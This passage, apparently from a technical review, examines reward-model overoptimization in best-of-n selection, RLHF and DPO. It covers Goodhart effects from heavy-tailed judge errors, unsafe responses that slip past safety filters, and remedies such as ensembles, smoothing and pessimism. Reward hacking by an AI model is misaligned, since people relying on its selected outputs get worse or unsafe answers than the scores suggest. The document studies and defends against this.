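Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats of KL divergence, so if the useful KL budget grows with log M, the useful n grows with M or a power of M. Drawing more candidates than that can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose among them.

The theory determines the cutoff only loosely. With 300,000 comparisons and full overlap between prompts (p = 1), the simple strategy runs out of ranked responses at an n of about 800, while the upper bound allows some gain up to an n of about 1.6 million. Developers would have to find the best n by experiment, but they can expect it to rise as they collect more comparisons.

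The gain rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. At full overlap, the data bound is 3.77 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the bound by about 37 percent. Doubling the number to 600,000 would add less than 3 percent. Additional data help more when prompts have little in common. If only one compared response in a thousand suits a new prompt, the same 500-fold increase nearly triples the bound, from 1.26 to 3.58.

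In this model, the gain keeps growing only if n and M grow together, which undercuts any argument that takes only one of them to infinity. The data limit the gain when M is fixed, however large n becomes, and the gain can't exceed σ√(2K) when n is fixed, even with unlimited comparisons.

The model doesn't represent learning very realistically. Real reward models generalize by scoring new responses according to their resemblance to old ones, which p captures only crudely. When responses share known features, as Zhu and colleagues assumed, the score of every response, including those nobody has compared, can be learned from enough comparisons with good coverage.

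The theoretical model also doesn't produce a hump, in which quality rises and then falls as the KL budget grows. The proxy in the proof assigns an average score to any response that nobody compared, so excess KL budget neither helps nor hurts. Trained reward models sometimes give such responses very high scores, and a search through many candidates finds them.

### Testing the law with up to 300,000 comparisons

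Aouad and colleagues tested whether trained reward models behave like the simple model. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and drew 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Splitting these into pairs gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total.

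The experiment varied the total number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset therefore covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The effect of M includes the effect of seeing more kinds of question, and 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would presumably have helped much less.

To test each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n. They then fitted four formulas to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each formula explains.

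| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the square root of log M explained 98.9 percent of the variation for the 1.7B proxy and 97.2 percent for the 4B proxy. Growth proportional to M or its square root clearly doesn't fit. The evidence for the square root of log M over plain log M is much weaker. Statistical tests favored the square root of log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy, the tests couldn't distinguish the two formulas in any setting, and plain log M fit slightly better with noisy labels.

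The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range. If we make them agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. The choice hardly matters in practice, since under either formula each further gain requires multiplying the data.

To make the noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues drew each choice at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response was often chosen when two scores were close. Of the resulting labels, 33.6 percent differed from the clean ones. The trend held with slightly looser fits, and it also held when they replaced best-of-n with the reward-tilted policy. The gold scores weren't normally distributed on the four prompts they examined, so the law doesn't seem to depend heavily on the assumption of normality.

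The cap of 8,192 candidates may have made the curve look flatter than it is, because the best-trained proxies might have peaked at a larger n and so gained more than was measured. The fits also test only the part of the law that concerns M. For the part that concerns K, Aouad and colleagues rely on their proof and on the earlier finding that the gold score at first rises in proportion to d.

### Collecting new comparisons along the way

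The theorem assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards. Developers can instead optimize the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. The new labels cover the kinds of response the policy has started to produce.

Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve in reinforcement learning if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds gives

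k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. At a given total distance, going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and going from four to eight adds only half as much.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and training the reward model on the combined data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives they tried. For most methods the gains tapered off after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

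### Direct preference optimization has the same hump

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same score but different losses. IPO moves the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses toward a fixed target, while SLiC stops widening it once it is large enough. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

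For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. Models trained with IPO declined less than those trained with the other two methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

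The law that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well when the win rate replaces the gold score. Their best-of-n law fits about equally well, so the experiment supports the finding that the win rate rises and then falls, but it doesn't determine the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. DPO's loss depends only on the odds between the two responses in each pair. Suppose the data on rice contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is then lowest when the model keeps the odds between A and B the same as in the reference policy. A model that does this has the lowest possible loss even if it nearly always answers with D, the recipe for fried rice. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so there are many ways to fit them, and some give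 high probability to responses that nobody has judged.

They confirmed this in a toy problem small enough to track the probability of every possible sequence. After training on a single comparison, all three methods had shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Among language models of the same size, those that ranked more pairs correctly didn't tend to have higher win rates, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found about ranking accuracy.

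Researchers are still looking for a way to prevent the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tests a modified DPO on summaries, with a gold reward model as the judge. The modified version stayed close to the reference policy and avoided the decline even with a weak penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) seeks a version of DPO that is mathematically guaranteed to avoid over-optimization.

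### What a model in place of humans can't show

A gold model gives the same answer every time, unlike people. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this difference matters by training on labels from crowdworkers, from GPT-4 with a single prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from several language models and prompts. The researchers flipped the simulated pool's choices at random a quarter of the time.

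With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool, stronger optimization raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. With labels from GPT-4 alone, the win rate didn't fall. A developer who had run only the GPT-4 experiment would have greatly overestimated how much optimization was safe. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1,024 look much better than reinforcement learning, but the crowdworkers' labels did not.

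The usual check, agreement with human annotators, wouldn't have caught this, because GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 65 percent of the time and a single human annotator did so 66 percent of the time. But GPT-4 was more consistent. Its repeated labels departed from their own majority in 10 percent of cases, while a typical human label departed from the majority of other human labels in 35 percent. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the variability of human labels causes the decline by making the reward model worse. If they are right, an experiment with clean gold labels will tend to overestimate the n at which the peak occurs.

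In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies were also all GPT-3 models with the same kind of training. This similarity may make it easier for a small reward model to imitate the gold model than to imitate human judgment, which would again make the results look too good. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their laws might fail for stronger policies.

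These experiments also can't detect mistakes in the gold model, because they treat its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimization also arises when labels don't match what people actually want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that made the same mistake as those human judges would have scored this as a success.

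With enough comparisons and candidates, the process in these experiments could at best converge to the response that the gold model scores highest. For the riddle about something full of holes, the best-of-10 answer, "A sponge", got a gold score of 0.48, and the best-of-30,000 answer, the pothole, got 0.55. The pothole was therefore the better answer by the experiment's measure, although most people would surely choose the sponge.

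## Why the size of rare scoring errors decides the limit

With some imperfect judges, the selected response keeps improving as n grows, while with others it improves and then gets worse, as Gao and colleagues measured. Which of these happens depends more on a judge's largest errors than on its typical ones, even if the largest errors are very rare.

A simple model shows why. Treat the proxy score U of a response as its true reward V plus an error X:

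U = V + X.

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest U. U can be high because V is high, which is what we want, or because X is high, which is useless.

### Normal errors slow the gain but don't stop it

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward:

ρ = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The quantity V − ρU has zero covariance with U, because Cov(V, U) and ρVar(U) both equal Var(V). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. Selecting a response for its high U therefore has no effect on V − ρU, which still averages zero. So, on average,

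true reward gained = ρ × proxy score gained.

Gao and colleagues call this mild form of Goodhart's law "regressional". The proxy score overstates the selected response's true reward by a constant proportion, so the true reward keeps rising however many responses are sampled.

If V and X have equal variance, ρ is one half, and the judge orders only 75 percent of pairs correctly. But at any n, it achieves √ρ, or 71 percent, of a perfect judge's gain. It needs about 100 candidates to match what a perfect judge gets from 16.

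### One huge error in a thousand responses

Now suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 responses exactly right. The other one triggers a flaw in the judge and is overrated by at least 10 standard deviations of true reward. The chance that a response is overrated by more than x standard deviations is 1/x³ for any x of 10 or more, so one in eight of the overrated responses is overrated by more than 20.

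By the usual measures, this judge is much better than the first. It orders 99.9 percent of pairs correctly, and its mean squared error is 0.3 instead of 1. The table gives the expected scores of the selected response in standard deviations of true reward.

| n | Normal errors: proxy score | Normal errors: true reward | Rare huge errors: proxy score | Rare huge errors: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
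| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 63 | 0.1 |

With 10 candidates, the second judge picks better responses because the sample probably contains no flawed ones. The true reward of its pick peaks at about 2.3 with around 130 candidates. A sample of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one flawed response, and a sample of 100,000 contains about 100. The winner is then the response that the judge overrates most, and its true reward is close to that of a random draw.

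The most likely cause of a very high score differs between the two judges. For the judge with normal errors, a score of 8 usually comes from a very good response and a large positive error. A true reward of 4 plus an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as an average response with an error of 8. For the judge with rare huge errors, a score of 20 almost always comes from an ordinary response with an error of about 20.

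### Where the boundary lies

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how such errors affect the true reward. In one of its models, the system returns a random response from those whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. Raising t has a similar effect to raising n.

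They assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and prove that the expected true reward falls back to the reference policy's average under three conditions:

- The true reward has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one big error is nearly always responsible.
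- Very high true rewards are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The judge with the rare flaw meets all three conditions.

The opposite result requires that the true reward have no upper limit and that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) go to zero as t grows. The expected true reward then grows without bound. Normally distributed errors meet the second condition.

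Errors with an exponential tail fall in between. If the chance of an error exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the chance of it exceeding x + 1 is always 1/e times as large. Selecting for very high scores then multiplies the probability density of each true reward v by eᵛ, which shifts a standard normal curve up by 1. As more candidates are sampled, the average true reward of the selected response levels off at one standard deviation above the mean.

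Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can't guarantee protection from errors in the reward model if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because some policy then reaches any given proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With the flawed judge above, a policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This would add 15 points to the average proxy score with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 responses would add the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The true reward would hardly change in either case.

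Training might not find such a policy, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Best-of-n would need many candidates to match one, because it makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. Matching the first of these two policies would take at least 10 million candidates per prompt.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were the only ambiguous result, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

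Random sampling gives little information about extreme scores, so the study also used a search algorithm that builds token strings to get high scores from Starling. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses. But Llama would write that string with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so best-of-n would never find it in practice. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

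This is mildly reassuring, because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. They don't prove it, though, and a sample of 16,000 can easily miss a flaw that affects one response in 100,000.

Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why the true reward fell in the experiments with gold reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, the judge scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1.

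These errors average zero and have thin tails, but nearly all the highest scores still go to mediocre responses, because noise with a standard deviation of 2 exceeds 6 about a million times as often as a true reward with a standard deviation of 1 does. The limit of the true reward is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre responses need less noise to reach a high score. With either limit, the true reward eventually stops improving as more responses are sampled. If the judge is noisy only about poor responses, with true rewards between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than a random draw.

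Something like this could well happen in practice. A reward model is trained on few strange responses, so it scores them less reliably, and strange responses are often bad.

### When a rise and fall is inevitable

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, don't separate the score into reward and error. They look at r(u), the true reward of a response at percentile u of the proxy scores. Best-of-n gives that percentile a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward is

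∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

Their main theorem is that, as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-n, the reward-tilted policy, and Best-of-Poisson, a new method that draws a random number of candidates. When the proxy scores are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same expected proxy score as the reward-tilted policy with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence.

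Despite its name, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows four outcomes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. In one counterexample, the true reward is 1 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n averages 0.73 with 25 candidates, 0.28 with 250, 0.70 with 2,500 and 0.08 with 25,000, so the average rises and falls twice as the number of candidates grows.

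A version that does hold requires r(u) to have a single peak. If that peak lies below the top of the proxy's ranking, best-of-n must eventually get worse, though it gets better first if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. This rise and fall is therefore inevitable for a judge that is right on the whole but wrong about the responses it ranks highest. Other imperfect judges need not produce it, as the case of normal errors shows, and the fall may begin at an n that nobody would ever use.

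Khalaf and colleagues also offer a way to find the turning point, called HedgeTune. The developer first collects responses with both a proxy score and a true reward, then converts the proxy scores to percentiles. HedgeTune solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n, which is where the slope of the expected true reward is zero. Adding candidates shifts probability from responses below percentile e^(−1/n) to those above it. At the best n, the shift gains as much as it loses.

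For example, let r(u) = u − u⁹⁹/2. The true reward follows the percentile closely up to about the 96th, then drops to 0.5 at the top, about the same as an average response. By the equation, the expected true reward peaks at 0.87 with n = 15 candidates and falls to 0.54 with 1,000.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed a proxy's scores for only the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses to one prompt. From about 50 candidates onward, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature got about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on labels from a gold reward model. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

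But HedgeTune needs true rewards for its calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every candidate. The sample must also be large enough to contain the rare errors. With 500 responses, a developer would probably miss the flaw that affects one in a thousand.

### Ensembles and smoothing

One earlier remedy was to take the lowest score from several reward models, which prevented a decline in experiments by Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

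The rare-flaw example shows how both can be right. If five judges have independent flaws, each affecting one response in a thousand, all five overrate the same response only once in 10¹⁵ draws. If a tenth of the flaws are common to all five, they still all overrate one response in 10,000. The best n then rises from about 130 to around 1,000, but the true reward still collapses eventually. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share some flaws.

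*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* studies soft best-of-n with an imperfect judge. Its analysis first converts scores to percentiles, so no error can be larger than 1. With a temperature of λ, the KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−1/λ)) ),

which never exceeds 1/λ, however large n becomes. With λ = 0.01 and a very large n, soft best-of-n behaves much like ordinary best-of-100. The judge with the rare flaw would then deliver a true reward of about 2.3 even with a million candidates. Smoothing therefore makes a large n safe, but the developer has to choose λ instead of n, and the right value again depends on how common the large errors are.

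The paper also gives upper bounds on regret. The bound for best-of-n depends on the judge's largest error on any response, while the bound for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of the errors. These bounds are too loose to predict performance. In the paper's numerical example, the lowest bound is about 5, although regret can't exceed 1.

An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fits the theory. GPT-4o rated how harmless the selected responses were, with up to 256 candidates per prompt. When Beaver, a weak reward model, selected the responses, sampling many candidates lowered the ratings, and smoothing reduced the drop. Both effects were small, since all the ratings with Beaver stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

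### Distrusting unfamiliar responses

Smoothing does not distinguish accurate high scores from mistaken ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to identify the responses that a reward model is likely to misjudge. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably atypical, so they subtract a multiple of the squared error from its score.

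The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512. "Caution alone" means picking the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model's score.

| Selected by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 |
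|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The small network learned only from GSM8K questions, but it also helped on the harder math problems in MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mix of reasoning tasks.

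On those two sets, caution alone beat caution combined with the reward model's score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers, which are often correct in this kind of task.

The choice of features also matters. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the output of a random network instead, the best accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the reward model's features.

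They also prove, for a simplified case with linear rewards, that caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(log n). In that case, caution's shortfall against the best candidate becomes negligible relative to that candidate's reward.

Caution penalizes brilliant but unusual answers along with strange bad ones, which matters more for creative writing than for arithmetic. It also can't detect errors in answers that look ordinary, such as the rice answer with tidy headings and a ten-day limit.

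### Adjusting to each prompt

The right amount of suspicion may vary from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it according to how the candidates' scores are spread near the top. It scales the scores to between 0 and 1, then compares the top √n scores with the next one down. The resulting estimate, κ, is large when many scores are close to the maximum and small when high scores are rare.

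The selection rule draws a candidate with score r with a probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and κ₀ is a constant that the developer sets. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the rule is nearly soft best-of-n. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weights grow only linearly with the score, as in a more pessimistic method based on the chi-squared divergence. With λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when α approaches 1. The ratio is 18 at α = 1.1, 2.9 at α = 1.5 and only 1.8 at α = 2.

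Hsu and colleagues tested the rule on math and multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n's performance typically rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's leveled off early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. The results were similar on open-ended instructions with a gold reward model. In that test, κ varied widely across 500 prompts.

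The "tail" in this method describes the proxy's scores, whereas Kwa and colleagues analyzed the tail of its errors. The supporting theory includes the errors only through their average size. The method treats two reward models with the same spread of scores identically, even if only one of them scores its top responses accurately. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

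### When a safety filter lets a few answers through

Many systems discard candidates that a safety model classifies as unsafe, then return the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that choosing the highest-scoring candidate can undo part of the filtering, because the filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses and the reward model may give them high scores.

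The result depends on which group produces the highest scores. Suppose 1 percent of all candidates are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response 63 percent of the time with 100 candidates and 99 percent of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, this can happen even when the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

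Their main experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the responses, and Beaver ranked the ones that passed. A separate classifier then labeled the selected responses as safe or unsafe. The share labeled unsafe rose from 9.1 percent with one candidate to 13.4 percent with 256.

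This happened mainly because an unsafe response outscored every safe one. With 256 candidates, that was the case in 11.7 percent of selections, while only 1.6 percent were unsafe because there was no safe response to choose.

Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, and kept the same candidates and filter. The unsafe share now fell from 9.1 to 6.8 percent as n grew. They also tried a more cautious selection rule that limits how far the choice can move from a random pick among the accepted responses. With Beaver, this rule kept the unsafe share closer to the random-pick level. With Skywork, it gave an unsafe share of 8.7 percent, worse than taking the top-scoring response, because it made less use of a reward model that tended to rank safe responses higher.

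## School mathematics scored by imperfect reward models

School mathematics is useful for studying imperfect reward models because the correct answers are known. Researchers can use a reward model to select from thousands of candidate responses, as a chat system would have to, and then count how often the selected answer is correct.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) simulated best-of-n with n up to 8,192 by drawing random subsets from a pool of about 20,000 language-model responses to each problem. They compared it with inference-time pessimism, a more cautious selection method of their own.

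The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with a single response, for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model and for Mistral-7B. A gain of 13.1 percent, for example, would take a model from 80 percent correct to 90.5 percent.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-8,192 (%) | Phi-3-Mini: pessimism (%) | Mistral-7B: best-of-8,192 (%) | Mistral-7B: pessimism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
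| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −5.61 | +0.87 | −12.10 | +4.15 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.10 | +5.61 | +22.46 | +25.41 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.12 | +12.03 | +58.31 | +57.30 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +13.12 | +12.44 | +63.69 | +53.19 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among more than 8,000 candidates gave worse results than sampling a single answer. Yu and colleagues found that this reward model did better on GSM8K than two newer ones of up to a billion parameters, so it isn't unusually bad for its size. With ArmoRM, best-of-n brought large gains and did better than pessimism.

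The comparison somewhat favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues report pessimism at its best setting but best-of-n with all 8,192 candidates, even where fewer would have worked better. They found that the two methods perform similarly when n is also tuned.

The ranking of the reward models also depends on the task. On the harder problems in MATH, best-of-n improved Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 41.7 percent with Llama-RM but by only 21.7 percent with ArmoRM.

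For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of the correct and incorrect answers separately. The reward model, ArmoRM, gave its highest score to a correct answer, and no wrong answer tied with it. On a problem like this, sampling more answers does no harm, even though ArmoRM scores many individual answers inaccurately.

### Coverage and squared error

To explain when best-of-n fails, Huang and colleagues analyze its regret, which is how far its expected true reward falls below that of some better policy. Their bound on the regret depends on two quantities.

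The coverage coefficient, C, measures how hard it is to imitate the better policy with samples from the reference policy. It is the average of

P(y under the better policy) / P(y under the reference policy)

over responses y from the better policy. A larger C means worse coverage. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in ten and the better policy keeps only the correct solutions, each of them becomes ten times as likely, so C is 10.

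The squared error, ε², is the squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy. Its square root, ε, is in the same units as the reward. The examples below use rewards between 0 and 1.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²).

The C/n term is the loss from missing good responses. Someone who knew the better policy could imitate it by drawing n candidates and accepting each with a probability proportional to the ratio above. This works for ratios up to about n. Because C is the average ratio, at most a share C/n of the better policy's output has a ratio above n. Best-of-n doesn't require knowing the better policy, but from the same candidates it always picks a response that scores at least as high as the imitator's, so its score falls short of the better policy's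 by at most about C/n.

The other part comes from wrong scores. Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error over the responses it selects is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most √n·ε.

The table gives the bound for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Cost of missing good responses | Cost of wrong scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
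| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 160. At 10,000 candidates, the bound equals the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing.

An error of 0.01 can do this much damage because it may come from a few responses. A reward model that is otherwise exact has this error if it overrates one response in 100 by 0.1, which can hurt best-of-100, or one in 10,000 by a full point, which can ruin best-of-10,000. The squared error is the same in both cases, so the bound has to allow for whichever is worse at the chosen n. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there are problems on which best-of-n does roughly this badly.

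The damage may be much smaller on an actual problem, because the reward model's errors may affect only responses that would never be ranked first. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of the damage from any particular reward model.

### A floor for every selection method

A cleverer way of choosing among the candidates can't remove this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

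¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the floor is 0.01. It doesn't depend on n, so it holds even with unlimited candidates.

In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score although the true rewards differ slightly, so the scores give the selection method no basis for choosing. If the method strongly favors certain responses, those may have below-average true rewards, and a random answer would have been better. If it stays close to the reference policy, it may fail to favor the better responses. The differences in true reward can be fairly large among rare responses, because these contribute little to an average over everything the reference policy generates.

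Best-of-n doesn't always reach this floor. The floor shrinks in proportion to the reward model's error, ε, but best-of-n's regret can shrink as slowly as ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of n. Making the error 1,000 times smaller makes the floor 1,000 times smaller, but may make best-of-n's regret only 100 times smaller.

The floor is lower if the system can submit several answers and only the best one counts. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) finds that submitting k answers lowers the floor by a factor of √k, so four answers halve it. This helps when a user can check a short list, but many users want a single answer they can rely on.

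### Pessimism step by step

Inference-time pessimism is designed to get as close to the floor as possible by penalizing policies that concentrate on rare responses. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues define so that it equals (C − 1)/2, where C now compares the selected responses with the reference policy. The average reward error over the selected responses is at most √(C·ε²), so penalizing a large C limits the harm from wrong scores.

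Maximizing the expected score minus β times this penalty gives each response y, with score s(y), the probability

P(y under the reference policy) · max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β).

Here β sets the degree of caution, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. The method approximates this distribution as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (s − λ)/β) over these responses is one. Any response that scores below λ gets a weight of zero.
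3. Go through the responses one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. A response with the highest possible score gets a probability of one.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return a random response or, as in the experiments, the one best-of-n would choose.

Suppose a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every correct answer 0.8. Most wrong answers score 0.2, but one response in 1,000 is wrong and scores 1. Best-of-n returns a correct answer about 95 percent of the time with 45 candidates, but only 0.03 percent of the time with 8,192, because the sample then almost certainly contains an overrated answer.

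With β = 0.05, the cutoff λ is about 0.31. Ordinary wrong answers fall below it, correct answers get a weight of 9.9, and overrated answers get 13.9. Overrated answers have only 1.4 times the weight of correct ones and are 100 times rarer, so the method returns a correct answer 98.6 percent of the time. It accepts a response after 14 draws on average, and further candidates hardly change the result.

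The success rate depends heavily on β. With β = 0.2, many ordinary wrong answers get some weight and the success rate drops to 37 percent. With β = 0.0001, only the overrated answers get any weight, so the method always fails.

Huang and colleagues prove that when β is set to about ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the floor apart from the constant. Developers don't know C or ε for a new problem, so they have to find β by trial on problems with known answers, much as they would have to find n. But they don't need to change β when more computation becomes available.

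Pessimism needs somewhat more candidates than tuned best-of-n. For the full guarantee in the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it needs roughly √C/ε, or about 300, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of this requirement is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues show that with fewer than about 1/ε candidates (100 here), any method can have a regret of about 1/n.

A KL penalty would be a less effective safeguard, because its exponential weights can favor overrated responses so strongly that no choice of β achieves the same guarantee. It can also require far more draws when responses are accepted one by one, on the order of e^(1/β) instead of 1/β. With β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws instead of 10.

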